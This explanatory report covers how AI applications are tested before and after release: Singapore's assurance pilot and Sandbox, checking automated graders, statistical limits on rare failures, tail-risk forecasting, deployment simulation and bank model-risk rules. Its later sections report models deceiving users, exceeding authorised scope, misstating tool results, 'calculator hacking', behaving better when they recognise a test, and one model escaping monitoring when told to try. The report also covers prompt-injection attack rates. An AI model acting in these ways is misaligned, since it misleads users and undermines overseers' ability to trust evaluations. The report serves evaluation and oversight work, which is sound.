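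In one pilot, Asenion tested for bias in a tool that scores job candidates' interview answers, sold by the Taiwanese company Mind Interview. Asenion assigned the same answers to invented candidates and varied only their gender and race. It then applied the "four-fifths rule" from US employment practice, under which a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the reference group's. For example, if a group's rate is 30% and the reference group's is 50%, the ratio is 60%, which calls for investigation. Different measures of fairness can conflict, so the organisation has to choose between them. An employer might care most about overlooking good candidates in one group, or about letting weak candidates through in another.

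When the results are poor, the tester examines the parts of the application, for example by removing one and repeating the test. If the application leaks as much data with its privacy instructions as without them, the instructions are not working. IMDA recommends some of this testing even when the results are good, for the reason the hospital's test showed.

For test sets, IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts on a narrow topic and 100–200 on a wide one. Sets of this size will expose common faults but reveal little about rare ones. Subject experts should help write the prompts, and a language model can expand a small set into a larger one. In the pilot, the testing firm AIDX used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts on a public health chatbot from Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency. It concluded that synthetic prompts were not enough without realistic user behaviour.

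Each organisation chooses its own pass thresholds before testing, as IMDA sets no universal ones. IMDA advises allowing no failures on benchmark prompts about the most serious subjects, such as terrorism or self-harm. In other cases, the organisation can compare the application with the people who used to do the work, similar products, the underlying model or, to catch regressions, its own previous version.

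Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. An application tested on all the prompts could give 80 unsafe responses and still meet the threshold. A single failure on a high-stakes subject, such as harmful specialist advice, therefore requires investigation whatever the overall score.

IMDA advises organisations to set thresholds before testing, but it allows two exceptions that weaken this advice. An organisation may lower a threshold after the test if it can justify doing so, for instance because it has added another safeguard. If it has nothing to compare its results with, it may also base the threshold on a quick trial with part of the test set. But an application that scores 80% in the trial will probably score about 80% in the full test, so meeting a threshold based on the trial does not show that 80%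 is good enough.

### How to check an automated grader

Human reviewers and language models were the two most common graders in the pilot. People can't read thousands of answers for every new version, so some grading has to be automated. But IMDA warns that a language model may grade the same answer differently each time, favour longer answers, or misunderstand the same things as the model it grades. To address this, IMDA recommends having human experts grade a sample of the answers.

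Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts grade 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge marks it wrong | Judge marks it right |
|---|---|---|
| Experts mark it wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Experts mark it right | 6 | 174 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 186 of the 200 answers, or 93%. Only 20 answers are wrong, so a judge that approved everything would agree on 90%. Kappa, the measure Maiorano used, corrects for chance agreement and is about 0.59 here. More importantly, the judge misses 8 of the 20 wrong answers. That might be tolerable for a shopping assistant, but a hospital would want a judge that misses fewer.

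Which errors matter depends on the job, so testers should look at misses and false alarms separately. The AI Verify Foundation did this for its open-source testing toolkit, Moonshot. For one safety benchmark, it chose a grading model that missed fewer unacceptable responses than the others it considered.

Once testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct its totals. In the example, the judge detects 60% of wrong answers and raises a false alarm on 3.3% of right ones. If it then marks 12% of a much larger set as wrong, the estimated true rate is:

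(0.12 − 0.033) / (0.60 − 0.033) ≈ 15%

This estimate is rough, because the 60% is based on only 20 wrong answers. It also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the new set. A judge that works well in English may miss more errors in Chinese, so testers need to repeat the check for each language and whenever the application or the judge model changes.

IMDA suggests checking borderline answers first and moving to a full human review if these reveal serious problems. This finds faults efficiently, but borderline answers are unusually hard to judge, so they do not give the judge's overall error rate. To estimate that rate, the experts need a random sample that includes answers the judge approved, because reviewing only flagged answers would not reveal the faults it missed.

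Experts also disagree with each other, especially about subjective matters such as sarcasm or implied prejudice, so it makes sense to have two of them grade some of the same answers first. If they often differ, the grading instructions probably need work before the testers conclude that the judge is wrong. If the testers rewrite the judge's instructions to fix its mistakes, they should check it on new answers, because it will look better on the ones they used to improve it.

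### The Sandbox and tests of agents

IMDA and the Foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025 according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026).

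Language and culture remained a large part of the work. Vulcan tested a Thai banking group's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. Another firm, Dynamo AI, tested a customer-service chatbot for religious, racial, political and royal sensitivities as well as the usual risks. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) concluded from the second case that an organisation cannot copy safeguards unchanged from one setting to another.

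Few of the pilot's applications had been agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions. The Sandbox included several, such as a recruitment assistant and an accounting application. Agents are harder to test partly because they can fail at any step. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds about 82% of the time and a twenty-step task about 67%. Real errors are rarely independent. For example, a wrong customer number at step two will spoil every later step that uses it.

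Testers who check only the final result can also miss errors made along the way. Suppose an agent sets up a new employee's accounts correctly but emails the password to an outside supplier. A tester who checks only the accounts will record a success. The AI Verify Foundation therefore advises organisations to log every action from the first day, and finds benchmarks more useful for testing an agent's components than for testing the whole task. Grading the log is difficult too, because several sequences of actions may be acceptable.

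The tester also has to build an environment for the agent, with an inbox, staff records and websites that behave like real ones, and choices made in building it could affect the result. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, designed a joint test around this problem. They gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding and web navigation, and looked for five kinds of data leakage. Some concerned whether the agent recognised sensitive data, such as a password, and others whether it distinguished colleagues from outsiders. The institutes agreed on the grading criteria and the main features of the software around the model, but each built its own environment to see whether that changed the findings. Most tests of business agents have only one environment, so they cannot use this comparison to separate the agent's behaviour from the peculiarities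 of the test.

Singapore's government and Google ran a separate trial of agents that operate a computer for about four months from August 2025. According to *AI Agents*, from the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), the partners chose three uses with different levels of risk, including automated quality assurance for government services. *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, reports strong potential for automation and services to citizens, as well as risks in oversight, cybersecurity, privacy and governance. An organisation can use these general findings to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often an agent is likely to fail.

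Human oversight may be the hardest part to test before release. The AI Verify Foundation warns that a person supervising an agent may become less effective over time. Someone who has approved 500 correct payments is likely to read the next one less carefully. The organisation would then be less protected, but a test of the software would give the same result as before.

### What the programme can tell a buyer

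The participants were volunteers, and organisations that invite outsiders to test their software are probably more careful than most. Even complete results would therefore be weak evidence about the average business application, and the published results are far from complete. There is no record in the cases described here of a deployer delaying or cancelling a release because of a test.

There is a reasonable case for this secrecy. A hospital or bank might not have taken part if it had to publish its failures. The programme also aimed to develop testing methods, which other organisations can copy without knowing the participants' scores. The finding about English and Chinese is useful to any company with multilingual customers, but a buyer can't learn from it whether the manufacturer's chatbot is now secure.

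The requirement for an outside tester also does not guarantee independence. It excludes the organisation that built or deployed the application, but a hired firm can still be a first party in ISO/IEC's terms. Whether a particular test was independent depends on who chose the questions, who set the thresholds and who could stop publication.

Participants asked for a way to accredit testing firms and for common standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. On 18 May 2026, Singapore announced an AI Tester Accreditation Programme to recognise competent firms. Accreditation should help buyers avoid incompetent testers, but it does not by itself give them access to the results, and an accredited firm could still test against a threshold its client had chosen.

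A vendor's statement that its product went through the pilot or the Sandbox therefore shows that an outside firm tested the application, not that it did well. The buyer should ask for the scores, the thresholds and when the vendor set them, and which version and languages the firm tested. If a language model did the grading, the buyer should also ask how many wrong answers it missed.

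## Estimating rare failures after release from a limited number of tests

IMDA suggests 100–200 test prompts for an application that covers a wide topic. Suppose the retailer's assistant passes all 200. The team can rule out a failure rate as high as 10%, because an assistant that failed that often would almost certainly have failed at least one test. But an assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass all 200 tests about 13% of the time, and on a site with a million conversations a day, it would fail in 10,000 of them.

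### The limit behind a clean run

If the assistant fails in a share *p* of conversations, it passes a randomly chosen test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The shortcut 3/*n* works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

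| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it could be zero, but the result is also consistent with 3,000 failures a day. One failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

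A score of 0% therefore means little without the number of tests. An OpenAI evaluation tests whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Twenty cases would show that Astra does better on this test, but would leave an upper limit of 14% on its true failure rate.

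The limit also depends on the grader. If it catches only 80% of failures, 1,000 passes put a limit of 0.3% on the rate of failures it can detect. The limit on the overall failure rate is 0.3% / 0.8, or about 0.375%.

Repeated scenarios weaken the result much more. Suppose the 1,000 tests are really 100 scenarios in 10 wordings each. An assistant that correctly handles one request about a late parcel will probably handle the other nine versions too, so those nine add less than nine new tests would. If results for different wordings of a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of tests:

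1,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 182

The limit is then 3/182, or roughly 1.65%. This is approximate because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average, not the chance of a clean run. The correlation is also hard to estimate when nothing has failed. If the grader also misses one failure in five, the limit rises above 2%, so the same 1,000 passes would be compatible with 20,000 failures a day.

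Published error bars can understate uncertainty. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI calculates confidence intervals for capability tests by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI warns that this method captures how much the model's results vary on the same problem, but not all of the variation between problems. The intervals can therefore be too narrow, especially when the model made few attempts and passed nearly all or nearly none of them.

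### Forecasting from the worst queries

One query may never produce a harmful answer while another produces one in every hundred attempts, yet a tester who tries each once will usually record two passes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". They used differences in this probability between queries to forecast failures among far more queries than they had tested.

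The main experiment covered requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A model without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers measured the elicitation probabilities in three ways. The method that needed the least computation was to read off the probability that the tested model assigned to one particular harmful answer, which doesn't require generating any text. The second method measured the probability of a key word within that answer. The third, which was the most realistic and needed the most computation, was to generate 100 or more answers to each query and count how many contained the key word.

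To make a forecast, the team took a small sample of queries and converted each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). It plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high, fitted a straight line and extended it to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line for the highest scores.

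A simplified example with invented numbers uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, which is two-thirds here:

| How rare the query is | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
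| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failure. Yet under the forecast, the worst query among 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about one time in eight.

The same numbers give the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which is 1 minus the product of every query's chance of a safe answer. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

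Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts by sampling 100 to 1,000 queries and predicting the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed badly, mostly when the probabilities were very small. The average absolute difference was under two percentage points. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For 10,000 queries, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

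The team also tried the method on ordinary business instructions. It generated 100,000 system prompts for jobs such as sales or medical assistance and gave the model multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned option the more likely choice. A model may also behave differently when using real tools than when answering multiple-choice questions.

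In all these experiments, the "deployment" was a larger sample of the same machine-written queries, not real use. The results therefore show only that the method can forecast failures across more queries of the same kind. A forecast based on ten queries also varies with which queries are sampled, and it fails if none of them is of the dangerous kind. If every test query is in English and the weakness is in Chinese, as with the manufacturer's chatbot in Singapore, extrapolation will not reveal it.

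Later work supports the idea that testing each request only once can understate risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models without trying to bypass their refusals. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge marked the answers, and even rare judging errors could inflate the results for 10,000 answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of requests at least one "harmful" answer.

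Sampling 10,000 answers for every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each such answer has a weight of 0.001. The tester would expect 50 of these answers in 500 samples from the altered model, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01%, the original model's rate. The same number of samples from the original model would usually contain none. On their benchmarks, the method needed 10–20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Pernice and Aranguri, who blended the output probabilities of a small model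 with those of a less safe variant, reported a 30-fold reduction. Both methods require access to a model's internals or its output probabilities, so a developer can use them more easily than a buyer.

Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording can change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude. If the wordings differ that much in the earlier example of 100 scenarios with 10 wordings each, their results have a correlation below 0.5, and the extra wordings add more information than the calculation assumed. A tester who tries only one wording per scenario therefore learns little about the scenario.

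### Replaying real conversations

Deliberately difficult tests can find weaknesses, but they don't show how often those weaknesses appear in use, where the rate can be very different. In its GPT-5.2 card from December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of live traffic and in 5.4% of conversations that resembled earlier cases of deception. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and demanded an answer in a strict format, the model made up an answer 88.8% of the time. Compared with GPT-5.1, deception in live traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, while the missing-image figure rose from 34.3% to 88.8%.

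The 1.6% came from an A/B test before the full release, so real users had already received the deceptive replies. OpenAI has since developed deployment simulation, a way to make such estimates without exposing anyone to the replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The candidate model writes the next reply. Automated graders then count how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occur, and another automated review looks for new kinds. After release, the same graders score live conversations to check the forecast.

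For GPT-5.4, the team compared about 700,000 live conversations from March 2026 with forecasts based on GPT-5.2's conversations. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
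| Stating facts it had privately marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The last, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts in five of the 20 categories missed by more than a factor of two. All five were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to release a model.

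The extremism figures also show that a test with no failures is weak evidence of safety in live use. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies on extremism in OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, yet the rate in live use rose about fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. At a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, a team would need roughly 65,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

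Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with those difficult prompts on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gave a worse forecast than the simulation in 11 of 20 categories but was no less accurate on the study's overall score. The simulation did better mainly where behaviour changed a lot, giving the more accurate forecast in 8 of 11 such categories. Reviewers most need to catch these large changes, but nobody knows in advance which categories they will affect.

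OpenAI's June 2026 post describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning that the team recorded them publicly before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues explain that they filed a first set before the March release, then improved the simulation and, in April, filed the set they mainly analysed. They say the model had been released by then, but no one on the team had looked at the outcomes. Only the first set could have informed the launch, and it showed no statistically significant advantage over either rival. After correcting two data errors that had favoured their method, the researchers no longer regard its advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmed.

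To find the source of the errors, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the live rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. One suspected cause was that the test generated replies with different software from the live service, which OpenAI says it has since fixed.

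Comparing the forecast with the observed rate makes a grader's blind spots harder to find, because the same graders produced both figures. If they miss a failure both times, the figures will agree but both will be wrong. User complaints cannot fully correct for this. When OpenAI had AI judges read live conversations, some of the problems they found appeared imperceptible to users.

The review for new kinds of misbehaviour has a limit similar to 3/*n*. The researchers assume that it will detect a new kind once at least ten examples appear in the sample, and they allow for up to ten new kinds, which raises the limit to about 20/*n*, or 0.003% for 700,000 conversations. The review found nothing new in GPT-5.4. In a retrospective check, it did find calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.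 A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things. A retailer can't let an untested assistant pay real refunds again, so another model has to imitate the refund system. Williams and colleagues tried this approach with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge model was asked which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

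A company that buys the model should be cautious about applying the ChatGPT figures to its own product. The study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, use through OpenAI's programming interface and conversations with file attachments, which account for much of the traffic that resembles a business application. Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the method on public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The retailer's own past customer conversations would suit its purpose better than either source, if its privacy terms allow it to use them.

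### Evaluation awareness

The 3/*n* limit, extrapolation from the worst queries and replay of old conversations all assume that the tests resemble use. This assumption can fail even when the questions are realistic, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own past work and asked whether each item came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9–100% of the items from conventional tests, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports almost the same rate, 5.1%, for simulated conversations. Mentions of being in an alignment test appeared in the model's written reasoning in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in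 live use.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 98.9% of 1,000 tests and passes all 1,000, only the 11 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 24%. The real effect is probably smaller, because GPT-5.2 identified the tests when researchers asked it directly and may not have noticed them unprompted. A model that notices a test also may not change its behaviour.

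Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects the results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this has already happened in alignment evaluations. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would in use. Test awareness can also cast doubt on measured improvements. In 2025, OpenAI reduced covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in tests, but cautioned that the model's growing ability to recognise a test might have affected the result.

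The problem has grown with newer models. The news site Transformer reports that Astra mentioned evaluation in its reasoning far more often than Sol did, and that it may notice tests even more often than this suggests because it puts less of its thinking into words. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that this made its own tests of Astra partly useless. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes escape monitoring when researchers told it to try. A model may therefore have noticed a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention it. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

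Replaying real conversations is the most promising remedy so far, because GPT-5.2 could hardly tell the simulated conversations from live use. That result covers only one model, so each new model needs the same check.

### Attackers and new uses

The 3/*n* limit treats each conversation as a random draw, but attackers look for conversations in which the model fails. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to take over the model. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, and once one of them finds a method that works, thousands of others can copy it.

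Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. OpenAI's card for Astra includes a stricter test, in which automated attackers adjust their approach over several messages and the model passes only if it withstands all of a fixed number of attempts. This test still covers only the attackers that OpenAI can build. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI said that its prompt-injection scores overstated the model's robustness because it could test only the attacks it knew about. The test sets also came from the same data as the training examples, so high scores did not show that the model could resist a new kind of attack.

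Ordinary use also changes. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this. They therefore suggest replaying the most recent conversations. They caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

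Suppose the retailer's new version can change delivery addresses. Few old conversations will contain such a request, because customers knew the assistant couldn't do it. A replay of 100,000 of them could show no failures without testing the new feature once. The team can write test cases, but the first evidence of how customers use the feature will come from a staged release. If the site has a million conversations a day, CDDO's initial stage of 5% would cover 50,000 of them. If one in 100 of those involves an address change, the team gets 500 relevant conversations on the first day. If it finds no failures among them, it could claim a failure rate below about 0.6%, provided it can recognise an address sent to the wrong person.

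## Bank rules on model risk in the United States and Singapore

Banks have long compared their models' forecasts with outcomes. For example, a credit-scoring model estimates how likely each applicant is to default on a loan, and a year or two later the bank can count how many borrowers did. Regulators call checking and controlling such models model risk management. In the United States, the standard text from April 2011 was SR 11-7, joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, also withdrew guidance on credit-scoring models from 1997.

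### How US regulators define model risk

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such theories. Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models. These consequences may come from decisions based on model output.

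Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets uses a machine-learning model to decide credit-card applications. The model's inherent risk comes from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and any gaps in its data. Other things being equal, a model that combines 300 variables has more inherent risk than one that combines ten.

Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. The bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the portfolio. If a model's score decides $4 billion of lending, exposure is high. Purpose is what the model is for, which the bank judges qualitatively. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than models that do neither.

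Exposure and purpose together determine materiality, or how much the model matters to the bank. A model that picks which customers receive a leaflet about the new card could be as complex as the credit score and still be immaterial. The bank might only list that model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter more, while the credit score needs much closer review.

An accurate model can also be risky if someone misuses it, for example by applying the card score to small-business loans. A single error can affect several models at once, for instance if one supplier provides wrong income figures to the bank's card, car-loan and mortgage models. The agencies therefore recommend assessing risk across models as well as one at a time.

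All of this depends on effective challenge, which is critical review by people who are able to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve applies it at every stage, from development to monitoring. The agencies add that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. A bank therefore doesn't need a separate validation department to have effective challenge, and having one is not enough if lending managers routinely overrule it.

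### Validating the credit score

Validation assesses whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limitations are. It generally takes place before first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it. Sound practice is then to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to add controls, such as a cap on how much lending it can approve.

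In the first part of validation, reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and the developers' tests. For the card model, they might ask whether the training data came only from years of low unemployment. Because the model has 300 variables, no economic theory will explain every weight, and the agencies accept that other checks may be more practical. Reviewers can compare the model with a simpler one, or use interpretability measures, such as an estimate of how much each variable moved an applicant's score.

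Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. With invented numbers, a year of card lending might look like this:

| Risk band | Accounts | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 104 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 3% | 150 | 163 |
| High | 2,000 | 8% | 160 | 214 |

If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation of the number of defaults in the high-risk band would be √(2,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 12. The band had 54 more defaults than the model predicted, about 4.5 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The medium band had 13 extra defaults, about one standard deviation, which is unremarkable. Borrowers don't default independently in a recession, so the number of defaults varies more than this calculation suggests, but the bank would still want to know why the error is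 concentrated among its riskiest customers. It might recalibrate the model, override its scores for that band or rebuild it.

The table omits everyone the bank refused. Some of them would have repaid, and the bank has no direct way to find out how many.

The third part is ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Defaults take months to appear, so lenders also watch for early signs in the applications. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of applicants in each band now (*a*) with the share when the bank built the model (*e*):

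PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

If the low, medium and high bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants at first and now hold 35%, 30% and 35%, the index is about 0.14. A common rule of thumb is to investigate above 0.1. The index shows that the bank is now using the model on a different mix of people, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong.

Banks commonly keep an inventory of models in use and under development, with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. Internal audit generally checks that the people responsible for validating the models did so properly, rather than repeating the validations.

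### The limits of SR 26-2

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have significant exposure to model risk because they use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

The guidance is also not enforceable. Ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although under a footnote the agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore shouldn't criticise the $50 billion bank merely for departing from the guidance on validation, but can act if the unvalidated score leads to unsafe lending.

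Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's risk management should guide its choice of suitable governance and controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. AI that is neither generative nor agentic remains in scope, so the guidance covers the card model however complex its machine learning is.

Even without the footnote, the definition of a model would probably exclude many chatbots. A language model calculates probabilities for the next word, but a customer who asks about a late fee receives a sentence, not a quantitative estimate.

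### The same steps for a bought-in assistant

Suppose the bank now buys an assistant, built on a vendor's language model, to answer customers' questions about fees, interest rates and their accounts. The steps used for the credit score would apply as follows:

| Step | Credit-scoring model | Bought-in assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality | Value of the lending it decides | How many customers rely on it, and what it can do to their accounts |
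| Conceptual soundness | Review of variables, data and assumptions | Review of the bank's own instructions, documents and tools; comparison with rival models |
| Outcomes analysis | Predicted and actual defaults | Answers checked against the fee schedule, where there is one right answer |
| Monitoring | Changes in applicants and the economy | Changes in customers' questions and in the vendor's model |

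The judgement of materiality, the statement of purpose, the inventory and the concern about shared weaknesses all carry over to AI models almost unchanged. If a bank uses the same vendor's model to sort complaints and summarise fraud cases, one bad update could disrupt both jobs.

Outcomes analysis only partly applies to the assistant. Checking simple facts is faster than checking loans, because the bank can look up the correct late fee today instead of waiting a year for a default. But the assistant makes no forecast like the credit score's prediction of 8%, which the bank could compare with the result. The bank therefore has to choose an acceptable error rate, build a test set and check the person or program that grades the answers. Some questions, such as whether a customer should move a balance to another card, may have no single right answer.

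The two systems also differ in what counts as an error. A good credit score is expected to be wrong about some individuals. Of 100 people with an 8% risk, about 92 will repay, and the bank sets its interest rates to cover losses on the other eight. A wrong statement about a fee does not average out in this way. In November 2026, the OCC identified invented answers about fees, rates, account status and policies as sources of legal liability and customer harm, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

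Limited access to the design is a problem with any vendor's model. SR 26-2 has a section on vendor models, which would apply if the bank had bought its credit score. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but maintain that the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice includes validating the product, in-house or through an outside party, and understanding its design, development data and performance. It also includes comparing outputs with outcomes, monitoring the product continually, and documenting and evaluating any adjustments the bank makes to suit its own business.

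Outcomes analysis can make up for much of what a credit score's vendor hides. Even if the bank never sees the formula, it can check whether 8% of its own borrowers in the top risk band defaulted. With the assistant, the bank has little access to the design and a much weaker test of the outcomes, so neither can fully compensate for the other.

The vendor can also change its model after validation. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the OCC recognises that validation at one point in time may be insufficient where outputs vary, or where updates, new prompts or third-party modifications alter a system's behaviour. The inputs to a credit score can drift too, but its formula normally changes only when someone decides to change it, and if the bank built the score, that person works for the bank.

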